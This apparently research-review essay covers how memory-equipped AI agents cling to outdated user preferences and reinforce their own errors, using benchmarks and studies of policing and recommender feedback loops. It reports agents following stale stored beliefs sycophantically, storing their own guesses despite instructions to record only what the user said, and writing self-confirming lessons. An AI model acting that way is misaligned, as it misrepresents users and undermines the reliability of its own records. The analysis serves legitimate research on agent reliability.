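In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens after retrieval. They define *memory-induced sycophancy* as an agent's tendency to follow a user's stored belief or preference when it shouldn't. One of their five tasks gives the agent a preference that the user has since revised, reversed or replaced. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole dialogue, it followed the outdated preference 16% of the time. When it used a memory system instead, the figure was 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

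When Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly 53% of the time. When Mem0 retrieved the old preference as well, accuracy fell to 26%. The old preference may not have caused the whole difference, since the cases in which Mem0 found only the update may have been easier for other reasons. But another system, A-Mem, retrieved both versions 99% of the time, and the model was right in just 24% of those cases. The model was given the new preference in all these cases, but the results don't establish that it recognised the old one as out of date.

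Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is retrieval. Xiang and colleagues found that wrong answers on four earlier benchmarks, including *STALE*, mostly came from missing evidence, whereas Chao and colleagues traced most of LightMem's failures on *STALE* to what happened after retrieval. Both could be right, because the main source of errors depends on the memory system and how many memories it retrieves. In the revised-preference task, though, LightMem retrieved the old version without the new one 71% of the time.

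### Knowing the answer and acting on the old belief

In tests by Chao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified a belief as out of date in 76% of the same-fact scenarios, but used the new fact in only 39% of the matching requests. In one scenario, a user moves from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini with LightMem answered that the user had moved to Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, as if the user still lived there, it began with advice about Seattle, although its memory was the same in both cases.

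This is the closest the benchmarks come to showing an agent that judges a memory outdated and acts on it anyway. It isn't quite proof, because the model was asked each question separately and may have inferred the move only when asked about it directly. Either way, Dana could check on her agent by asking what she is working on, get the right answer, and still find drafts for A the next morning.

Li and colleagues have stronger evidence that knowing a preference doesn't guarantee acting on it. When they told the agent the correct setting, it behaved accordingly for most settings, but not for five, including keeping replies terse and leaving out the reasoning. On those five, telling the agent raised how often it chose the correct setting from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that fit the preference rose only from 24% to 59%. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section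 giving three reasons for its answer. No outdated memory was involved, so these failures came from the model's default behavior.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on *VitaBench 2.0* by giving models the user's true preferences. Claude models then completed 51.2% of tasks on average and DeepSeek models 52.7%. The models failed about half the tasks even with this information, so poor tracking of the user can't be the only cause of low scores on that benchmark.

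### What a wrong memory does to a long task

The studies so far mostly score single answers or short tasks, but an always-on agent may act on a mistaken belief through many steps. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested this in *The Compliance Trap*. They gave web-browsing agents a short written memory with plausible but wrong advice for the task, and compared each attempt with one that had no memory.

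On 77 tasks, the five models followed the wrong advice at the first step between 63% and 72% of the time. Stronger models were no better at rejecting it, and following it hurt their results more. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without the memory. The weakest model fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%. The trap in the title is that agents of different ability follow the advice about equally often and then do similarly poorly.

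The researchers chose those 77 tasks because memory affected their outcome, and this selection probably exaggerates the damage. They therefore built another 231 tasks, typically 15 steps long, without selecting them by outcome. Wrong memories lowered success on these tasks by 9.5 to 26 percentage points, but had no consistent effect on a benchmark of three-step tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when it saw the wrong memory at every step than when it saw it only at the first step. An always-on agent reads its notes at the start of every run, so it gets the same kind of repeated exposure to an outdated note. Once a wrong memory had led the two Qwen models off the path they would otherwise have taken, they returned to that path in only 7% to 15% of cases.

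However, Chen and colleagues tested bad advice about how to do a task, not an outdated record of what someone wants. An agent can discover from a web page that advice is wrong, for example when a button isn't where the agent expected it. But work on A can go well after Dana has stopped caring about it, so the agent may see no sign of the change. Agents might therefore recover even less often from outdated priorities, though these experiments can't establish that.

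### The opposite mistake

Every *STALE* scenario contains a change, so an agent that distrusted all its old memories would get every direct question right. That agent would be useless to a user whose priorities had stayed the same. Dana needs an agent that notices her move to B but doesn't abandon A because of one busy week.

Blanket warnings make agents trust their memory less, even when it is correct. In the *Compliance Trap* experiments, telling Qwen3.5-27B to verify its memory before acting reduced the harm from wrong memories by 17.2 points, but also the benefit of helpful ones by 11. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This made it better at putting evidence before memory in some set-ups, but 13 to 21 points worse at using valid preferences. Asking it "Are you sure?" made it worse at picking the current preference with every memory system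 they tried.

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to measure both mistakes together, using 2,400 simulated relationships between a user and an assistant. Each lasts 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user sees new evidence and changes their mind, while in others there is no new evidence and the assistant should not change its picture of the user. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

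One score measures how well a model follows a real change, where 1 means it matches the user's new position and 0 means it is as far off as if it had never updated. With access to past sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.74. These results are good compared with those in *STALE*, probably because the models had just read the session in which the change happened and had to state the user's beliefs outright.

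Claude led by 0.81 to 0.61 on a second score, which measures how well a model resists change without evidence. Apart from GPT-4o, the models that followed real changes better mostly resisted false ones better too, so the figures don't support Myakala and colleagues' conclusion that all the models trade off one ability against the other. The second score is also faulty, because its formula multiplies the model's change by the user's actual change. If the user hasn't changed at all, the model gets full marks whatever it did.

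A third score is more useful. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model revised its picture of the user, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. A perfect score would be 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B 0.19. Even these older models could partly tell when to update, and the better ones could do so on personal values, the topic closest to priorities.

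### Invented users and planted changes

None of these six studies follows real users. Language models or researchers invented the people, decided when their priorities would change and wrote the clues. The trial of Dawn, the agent that proposed actions after watching people's computer use, did follow real people, but some for as little as four days. Researchers can score an agent on planted changes because they know the right answer, but planted changes can't show how often real priorities change or how many clues people leave when they do. Without those figures, we can't use a benchmark score to estimate how much of the time Dana's agent would be wrong about her.

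The planted changes are also more abrupt than many real ones. Each *STALE* scenario depends on a single remark, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out gradual change and repeated updates. Dana's interest in A might fade over three months without any remark that signals it. An agent would have to notice that she opens A's files a little less each week, which is a different skill from seeing what a lease in Portland implies.

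Most of the evidence in these benchmarks is conversation. *VitaBench 2.0* comes closest to observed behaviour, with an average of 2,093 recorded events per user, but most of those events are steps towards a purchase. A purchase shows what a person wants more directly than a day's work on A does. An agent that struggles with plain remarks in a chat will probably find work logs harder to interpret.

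## How can an agent's own work confirm what it already believed?

An always-on agent can reinforce its own beliefs because it writes part of the record it learns from. If it believes A is Dana's priority, most of its drafts, edits and notes will be about A, and they end up in the same record as whatever she did herself.

### Four ways the loop can close

The simplest way is a logging error. The agent edits A's files overnight through Dana's account, the file history lists the edits under her name, and the next run counts them as her work.

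An agent with a perfect log can still mislead itself if it tries only what it favours. It drafts something for A every night, Dana uses a few of the drafts, and the agent records each one as a success. It never drafts anything for B, so it has no results for B to compare with those for A.

The agent can also read silence as approval. After Dana switches to B, she stops opening the drafts for A but doesn't complain about them, so the agent concludes that they are welcome.

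Finally, the agent can forget which of its beliefs were guesses. In March it writes that Dana "seems to be focusing on A". In a later run it shortens this to "Dana's focus is A", and in the run after that it treats the sentence as something she told it.

Each of these needs its own fix. Recording who made each edit would correct the logging error, but it wouldn't tell the agent how Dana would have liked a draft for B. The drafts can also create another feedback loop by leading Dana to spend more of her own time on A. Labelling can't fix that, because the work really is hers.

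### When the log fills with the agent's own work

Suppose Dana has switched to B, but 40% of the entries in the log are the agent's own work, all of it on A. The other 60% are hers, and one in five of those is on A, as usual for someone whose priority is B. The share of entries on A is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The agent still assumes that every entry is Dana's, so each one shifts its odds by the usual factor of 4. There are 52 A entries for every 48 B entries, so the odds in favour of A keep rising, and the agent becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more data.

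To find the point at which this starts, write a for the agent's share of the log. The odds fall only if A entries make up less than half of it:

a + (1 − a) × 0.2 < 0.5, which gives a < 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

Once the agent's own work exceeds 37.5% of the log, the agent can correct itself only by luck. At 40%, with one entry a day, there is about a 3% chance that a run of B entries will ever bring the odds back to even. An agent that works every night could easily pass this threshold.

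A smaller share still slows the agent down. The table assumes that Dana spent 60 days on A before switching, and that the agent's share of the log was the same before and after:

| Agent's share of the log | Entries on A after the switch | Days on B until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60 |
| 10% | 28% | 87 |
| 20% | 36% | 146 |
| 30% | 44% | 360 |
| 35% | 48% | 1,110 |
| 40% | 52% | Never, on average |

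The threshold also depends on how much of Dana's work matches her priority. If that fraction is q, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2q), which is 47% when q is 0.95 and 17% when q is 0.6. An agent is therefore most likely to get stuck when other people control most of its user's calendar.

Above the threshold, the agent will find support in the log for whichever belief it started with, even if Dana behaves in exactly the same way. If the agent had believed in B, it would have spent its 40% on B, and B would have made up 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88% of the log.

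The log has enough information to identify Dana's priority, but the agent misreads it because its assumptions are wrong. An agent that knew its own share of the entries would expect 88% of all entries to be on A if A were Dana's priority, and 52% if B were. It would multiply its odds in favor of A by only 0.88/0.52, or about 1.7, for each A entry, and still divide them by 4 for each B entry. If 52% of the entries were on A, it would conclude that Dana's priority was B.

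An even better method is to record *provenance*, meaning where each piece of evidence came from, and in particular whether the user or the agent produced it. An agent with this record can ignore its own entries and learn from Dana's alone, which is about a quarter faster than adjusting for its average share. But joint work is harder to label. If Dana changes two words in the agent's draft and sends it, either of them could reasonably count as the author.

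### Police patrols and the urn model

Tracking provenance can't supply evidence that the agent never collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that decides where to send police. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, and the software learns from those discoveries and sends officers back to the same places. Similarly, the agent learns whether Dana likes its drafts only on the projects where it writes them.

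Ensign and colleagues represent the software's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Say one officer covers two districts, north and south, and each district has its own colour. Each morning the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes it more likely to send the officer there again.

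Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. The urn settles on a fixed mix, but chance and the starting balls determine that mix, so running the software longer does not correct a wrong split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from no patrols in the north to all of them. If it starts with nine north balls and one south ball, the north's long-run share averages 90%.

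If the crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added will be a south ball 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of the time. The south's share of patrols then tends to rise above half, which increases its share of discoveries, which in turn tends to increase its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the software ends up sending every patrol to the south.

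An agent that chose its nightly project this way would eventually identify the project whose drafts Dana uses more often. But it would badly misjudge how much more she cared about that project, and would do no work on another she valued almost as highly.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because residents call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the discovery rates are 10% in the north and 30% in the south, and the software weights reports and discoveries equally. The north then has a quarter of the crime, and the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives it 18% of the patrols. Without the reports, it would get none. Dana's unprompted remarks about B help her agent in the same way, since she can make them whatever it is working on. But they wouldn't fully correct its picture of her if it also kept learning from its own results in the usual way.

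### Correcting for where the agent looked

Ensign and colleagues' correction makes the software ignore some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. If p is the north's share of the balls, and N and S are the two discovery rates, then

chance of recording a crime in the north = p × N × (1 − p)

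chance of recording a crime in the south = (1 − p) × S × p

Both expressions contain the factor p × (1 − p), so the records accumulate in the ratio N to S, and the current pattern of patrols no longer affects that ratio. If officers spend 90% of their days in the north, the software drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the south. Horvitz–Thompson estimation, a method from survey statistics, would get the same result by keeping every record and dividing its weight by the chance of collecting it.

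Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of drug crime in Oakland. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. With discoveries alone, the ordinary urn sent every patrol to that district, while the corrected urn settled close to the right share. Filtering the input in the same way also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without any change to the program. The simulations assumed that discoveries and reports match the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail where that assumption is false.

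Dana's agent could use this correction for the results of its drafts. If it spends 90% of its nights on A and the rest on B, it should give each success on B nine times the weight of a success on A. It can leave out entries that only record its own activity, so those don't need weighting. If it never works on B, it has no results there to weight, so it would have to try B now and then, for example through random probes. Recommender systems have the same problem with items they never show.

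### What users let pass

An agent can also shape the evidence through what it says. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) examined how users respond when an assistant repeats what it thinks it knows about them. They were studying privacy, so they looked at personal attributes such as age, occupation and health insurance rather than priorities.

Kaneko and colleagues had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a US Census survey. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant, which wrote a summary after every session. The experiment had two versions, and the assistant could read its earlier summaries during a conversation in only one of them. The users made the same requests in both. The researchers repeated the experiment with four different models as the assistant.

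By the end, assistants that had used memory could correctly infer about 59% of the attributes from their summaries, compared with 53% for those that hadn't. The difference came from users' replies. In their opening messages, users disclosed attributes at about the same rate with or without memory. Later in a session, 18.5% of their messages gave away an attribute's exact value when the assistant had memory, compared with 12.1% when it didn't.

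Assistants with memory brought up something from an earlier session in 38% of their responses, often by assuming it was still true. For example, an assistant might plan someone's week around their changing shifts without asking whether they still worked shifts. When an assistant mentioned or assumed something about a user, the user affirmed it 28% of the time and corrected it 5% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the user didn't comment on it.

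Most of what the assistants brought up was correct, so few corrections would be expected overall. But even when an assistant carried forward a wrong value, users corrected it only 31% of the time, and in 68% of cases they neither corrected it nor declined to discuss it. They let 66% of all mentions pass in this way, so silence was about as likely whether the value was right or wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and the assistant could learn almost nothing from it.

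The assistants also recorded their own guesses, although their instructions were to summarise only what the user had said and to leave out assumptions. They recorded 45% of the wrong values they had carried forward, and in 33% of cases they inferred the same wrong value at the next check.

### Measuring the loop

The mistakes behind these figures could be independent of one another. To test whether each mention made later ones more likely, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations from session 40 for ten more sessions while another model edited the assistant's responses. The editor removed every mention of a random group of attributes and left mentions of another group in place.

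They also replayed single responses with and without the mentions to measure how much one mention affected the user's next message. From that effect alone, removing the mentions should have prevented about 9 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes. It prevented 21, because users disclosed the exact value of 58 per 1,000 untouched attributes and 37 per 1,000 edited ones. The reduction was 2.3 times the predicted size, and 2.0 times in a version where users avoided stating their attributes directly. The gap also widened over the ten sessions, as it should if each disclosure leads the assistant to mention the attribute again.

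A pilot with eight real people found a similar pattern. Each had 30 sessions about matters in their own lives, with the assistant's memory switched on and off in blocks of five sessions. The researchers tracked eight attributes and asked participants not to state any of them. For every participant, the assistant made more of its first correct inferences about these attributes with memory on than with it off. Participants left 80% of the assistant's mentions of these attributes uncorrected. The researchers didn't record participants' true attributes, so they couldn't measure how often participants let a mistake pass.

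The researchers kept the simulated users' attributes fixed, replacing any request that would have changed one. The experiment therefore shows how an agent's statements feed back into its record, but not how long the agent would keep a belief after it stopped being true. Dana might also correct a mistake about her main project more readily than one about her housing, but she has to read the agent's message first.

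### Keeping the guess out of the reply

Kaneko and colleagues' most successful remedy was a short instruction to the assistant not to state the user's attributes, assume them or ask for confirmation unless the user raised them. In tests on two of the models, the share of responses that mentioned these attributes fell from 54% to 12%. The share of attributes that the assistant could infer fell to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness did not change, and the assistant kept most of memory's improvement in continuity between sessions. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries removed much more of that improvement.

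Dana's agent could likewise stop opening its messages with "since you're focused on A". Whatever she then said about A would be better evidence of her priorities. But a fresh draft every morning would still imply that A matters, even if the message that came with it were neutral. The remedy was also meant to leave the assistant knowing less about its users. Dana's agent needs to know her priorities, so it would need another way to get the evidence it had stopped prompting her for.

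### When the agent reads only its own notes

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody replies. They gave a language model a store of ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure for a made-up company. Nine of the records had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the model received eight records chosen at random, answered a plain question about the fact and added its answer to the store without deleting anything.

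Most runs ended near one of two extremes. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 with less than a third false, and only 8 in between. Two runs of Gemma 3 27B show how small the initial difference can be. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, it gave the true figure anyway, as it did in 148 of its 150 answers, and finished with 7% of the stored records false. In the other, it repeated the false figure and finished with 99% false.

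The runs split this way because the models repeated the falsehood more often when more of the records they read contained it, so each answer made later answers more likely to match it. A simulated reader that gave false answers at a fixed rate, whatever it read, ended with a more even mix of true and false records far more often. A larger model did not solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

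The models were easier to mislead about the invented facts than about real ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the capitals of 36 real places. When every record a model read was false, it repeated the falsehood 41% of the time for places where its prior knowledge was strongest, 71% where it was weakest, and every time for the invented facts. Dana's priorities are probably closer to the invented facts, because a model has no knowledge of her from its training. But her agent also gets new evidence from her, which the models in this experiment never did.

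### Early evidence counts for more

Chen and colleagues then added some outside truth, which they call grounding. At 5, 15 or 45 of the 150 steps, they wrote a true record into the store instead of the model's answer. They placed these steps at the start, spread them evenly or left them to the end. These are the shares of runs that ended with a mostly false store, compared with 47% without grounding:

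| True records added | Early | Evenly spread | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding 5 true records at the start more than halved the failures, while adding 45 at the end made no difference. This is partly because each true record dilutes the false ones less as the store grows. Adding one true record to a store of n multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which reduces it by about 9% when the store holds 10 records but by less than 1% when it holds 150. Early records also affect the answers the model writes from then on.

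Each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs. With 15 true records, the benefit of early grounding was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance. In the larger set of 220 runs, 79% of ungrounded runs ended mostly false, so the 47% was probably low by chance. The schedules ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs for each.

Dana's correction is most useful soon after she switches from A to B, before the agent has written many more notes about A. If she confirmed in March that A was her priority, that was true then, but after the switch it strengthens the wrong belief. Even if she corrects the agent early, everything it wrote in the spring can outweigh her correction unless it gives old notes less weight.

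All these results also depend on how the agent searches its store. When Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with the usual similarity search, the model kept getting the same eight records. Of the runs that began with one false record in ten, 3% ended mostly false, down from 53% with random selection. Of those that began with nine false records in ten, 100% ended mostly false, up from 93%. Similarity search thus tended to preserve whichever kind of record was in the majority at the start, so it would tend to preserve the errors in Dana's agent's store, which is mostly wrong after her switch.

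Two safeguards that seem sensible did badly. The first accepted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of the store. When the store was already mostly false, this kept true records out, and every model ended with about 99% of its records false. The second marked each record with its source, which didn't reduce the number of runs that ended mostly false. These marks helped only when they distinguished true records from false ones. In Dana's log, the source would be informative because only her own entries depend on her priority. But the agent would have to give its own entries less weight, not just label them.

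### When users reward the mistake

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that also includes the user's reactions. It gave models both sound and misleading memories on topics such as health and finance, then asked three rounds of related questions. After each round, the model's answer was added to its memories. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

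When models stored their own answers in the question-and-answer tests, the share of unsafe answers rose between the first and third rounds for only two of the six models. With feedback from the biased user, it rose for all six, though barely for one. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it went from 84% to 81% without feedback and from 85% to 89% with it. In tests with longer tasks and software tools, all six models got worse even without feedback.

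Xie and colleagues planted the misleading memories deliberately and tested models that are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave in ordinary use. The effect of the feedback still matters for Dana's agent. She may thank it for a polished draft on A because the draft is good, and the agent may take her thanks as a sign that A is what she wants.

### Why deleting the note may not be enough

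Deleting a mistaken note, such as "Dana's focus is A", may not correct the agent's belief. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a stored rule affects what an agent does, and the agent later draws new rules from the record of what it did. It can therefore recreate an error after someone has deleted the original, which they call *error reproduction*. The agent could delete its note about Dana, reread the four months of drafts it wrote for A, and conclude again that A is her focus.

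Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records of past tasks but not the conclusions, so their agent works out fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. They compared this with storing the guidance, using two models on household tasks in a text-based game and on simulated online shopping. Discarding the guidance raised success rates by 3 to 28 percentage points across all four combinations of model and task. This is good evidence against storing such guidance automatically. The evidence that errors in earlier rules carry over into later ones is weaker, because it consists of associations between the two. Fresh guidance also depends on the same records, so an agent that kept its drafts for A without recording where they came from could still mislead itself.

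An agent can also go wrong when it writes the note. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes a mistake, reflects on it, and stores a lesson that endorses it. In the paper's example, an airline's rules forbid customers from paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. When the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves the advice to reorder them and try again.

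On a set of retail tasks, 22% of the lessons that agents stored after reflecting on their own work were traps of this kind. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 5% by splitting the work among three different models. Two did each task, the third compared their attempts and proposed lessons, and the first two had to approve each lesson separately. However, the extra review also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

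They also tested what to do about a bad lesson that an agent had already stored. With the lesson in place, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 runs. Removing the lesson reduced this to 30%, and correcting the lesson reduced it to 20%. They had selected cases in which the agent retrieved a bad lesson, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The result still suggests that Dana's agent should replace its old note with "Dana moved from A to B in June" rather than just delete it.

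Review helped in this experiment, probably because Zhu and colleagues' reviewers could compare each lesson with the shop's rules and the results of the attempts. Chen and colleagues' majority rule did harm, probably because it compared new records only with old ones. Nobody has written down rules for what Dana wants, so a second model reviewing her agent's notes would probably approve the same mistake unless it had evidence from Dana herself.

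## What have recommender systems shown about feedback loops?

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or posts to offer people, and learn from how people respond. This loop resembles the one between Dana and her agent, and researchers have studied it for longer and on far more people. In simulations, the loop often pushes users' interests to extremes. Studies of real platforms have found clear effects on what people watch and whom they follow, but mostly small or undetectable effects on what they think.

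### Rank, show, click, retrain

A recommender scores the available items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. The company then trains the next version on which of those items the user clicked, and the new version ranks the items again.

The chance that a user clicks on an item is

P(click) = P(shown) × P(click | shown)

The clicks therefore reflect the system's choices as well as the user's taste. Suppose a system shows someone 900 gardening videos and 100 sailing videos, and they click on 5% of the gardening videos and 10% of the sailing ones. Gardening gets 45 clicks and sailing gets 10, so a system that only counted clicks would rank gardening above sailing. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. As with the police patrols, the system could correct for how often it showed each kind of video, but not if it had never shown sailing.

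An item's position in the list also affects whether users choose it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates users who multiply an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its position. The formula is meant to approximate real click rates. These simulated users pick the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them more than six times as much.

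Testing a recommender on past clicks can hide the problem, because such tests favour systems that resemble the one that chose what users saw. Dana's agent could likewise predict her log well because its own drafts helped shape that log.

### A loop with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose one item and new items arrived. The researchers compared several common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that based its recommendations on how much each user would actually enjoy each item.

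To measure how alike users became, researchers in one study paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When they trained the recommenders only once, this overlap rose slightly and then returned to its level under the ideal system. When they retrained after every step, the overlap rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and kept rising without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment had generally become the most like the users they were paired with.

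An agent that updates its notes after every run is closer to the repeated-training case. But the simulation probably understates the benefits of recommenders, because its users already knew an average of 98% of an item's value before choosing it, and real users have more to discover. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify became less like other listeners, after adjusting for the wider range of music they now played. That result covers the whole service, though, including music people found for themselves.

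### When the recommendations change the user

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change as well. In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and each time the system shows the item, μ can rise or fall. They call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they started:

weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

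strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

The double bars stand for the distance between the user's interests at time t and at the start. Degeneracy is weak if that distance eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again afterward, and strong if it grows without limit and stays large.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if a system keeps showing a user an item forever, the user's interest in it degenerates under fairly mild conditions. Weak degeneracy requires some level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising interest, and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that the average change is clearly upward when interest is high enough and clearly downward when it is low enough.

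Their simulation illustrates why interest can run away. A user clicks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 88% when μ is 2. A click raises μ by δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ, so the average change is

δ × (2p − 1)

With δ = 0.01, this is zero when μ is 0, +0.0076 when μ is 2, and −0.0076 when μ is −2. High interest tends to rise further, and low interest tends to fall further.

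Interest in an item can meet the condition for weak degeneracy without ever becoming extreme in practice. About half the items in the simulation had a negative δ, meaning that each click lowered the user's interest, as with a song they were getting tired of. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't cover these items, because interest in them keeps returning towards zero. These items do meet the weak condition, since a long enough run of chance outcomes could take interest to any level. But with δ = −0.01, μ would take an average of more than a billion billion showings to rise from 0 to 1.

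### Exploration and new items

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders that each showed five items from a pool of 100 at each step. Interests moved fastest when the system always chose the items with the highest δ, and next fastest when it knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five. Interests moved more slowly with Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method, two learning systems that sometimes tried uncertain items. Random recommendations were slowest, but interests still moved because every item came up about once in 20 steps.

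An accurate user model can speed up the changes a recommender causes in its user's interests if the system always acts on that model. Exploration, in the form of a little random noise added to the accurate system's ranking, made interests move faster because it uncovered items that were easier to reinforce than the user's initial favourites. Adding more noise then slowed the change.

Adding new items worked better for some systems. A system with a fixed pool must show at least one item over and over, but it can limit how often each item appears if the pool grows fast enough. When the number of added items grew with the square root of time, random recommendations stopped degenerating and the upper-confidence-bound method nearly stopped. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, the same number it showed. The two systems that exploited exact knowledge of the user degenerated at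 every growth rate tested. Dana has only a handful of projects, so her agent can't use this remedy.

### A user who is always ahead of the prediction

Jiang and colleagues treated every item as separate, but real recommenders assume that someone who likes one sailing video will probably like another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The method multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the item's list and adds up the results to get a score s. It then estimates the probability that the user will like the item as 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

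Kalimeris and colleagues assume that recommendations strengthen existing tastes, so a user is more likely to like a promising item than the system predicts, and less likely to like an unpromising one. For example, when an item's score is 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but the true chance for a moderately sensitive user is 79%. The system then raises the score, and the true chance again exceeds the new prediction.

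If the items vary in every feature that the system tracks, this process has only one equilibrium, in which every score is zero and the system predicts no preference. The equilibrium is unstable because any initial preference gets stronger. However, Kalimeris and colleagues largely assume this result by defining a user whose tastes are always stronger than the system predicts. Their proof shows what follows from that behaviour, but it gives no evidence that people behave that way.

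In their simulations, updating the system's model of the user more slowly weakened the feedback loop. Slower updates would reduce the influence of Dana's agent on her interest in A, but would also delay its response when she moved to B.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users whose recommended videos had been over 25% borderline nudity for a week, and cut the scores of such videos by 90%. Over three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each group, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The recommender had apparently been showing them more of it than was good even for engagement. But they didn't measure what users wanted before and after, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommender had changed users' tastes.

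### Listening on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They mapped songs so that those that often share a playlist were close together, then measured how widely each user's listening spread across the map. For the vast majority of users, the songs they found themselves were more varied than those Spotify chose. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also moved away from Spotify's choices.

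Neither pattern proves that the recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something new. The variety of people's listening was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between measurements a year apart. But that correlation is based on how users ranked among people who listened a similar amount, so it would not drop if everyone's listening narrowed equally.

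A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) recommended podcasts to Spotify users based on either their music history or what was popular in their demographic group. The personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by about 29% and made each user's podcast listening less varied. They therefore changed what people listened to, though they may not have changed what people liked.

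### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right content, and had four bots watch the first 60 videos in each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

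On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time. Most of the partisan viewing seems to have come from people's own choices rather than the recommender.

A further experiment tested how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's interests change. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, sidebar recommendations were as moderate as those for someone with no far-right history, whether the bot had started with 30 videos or 120. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially for bots that had started with 120, and still showed an occasional far-right video 90 videos after the switch.

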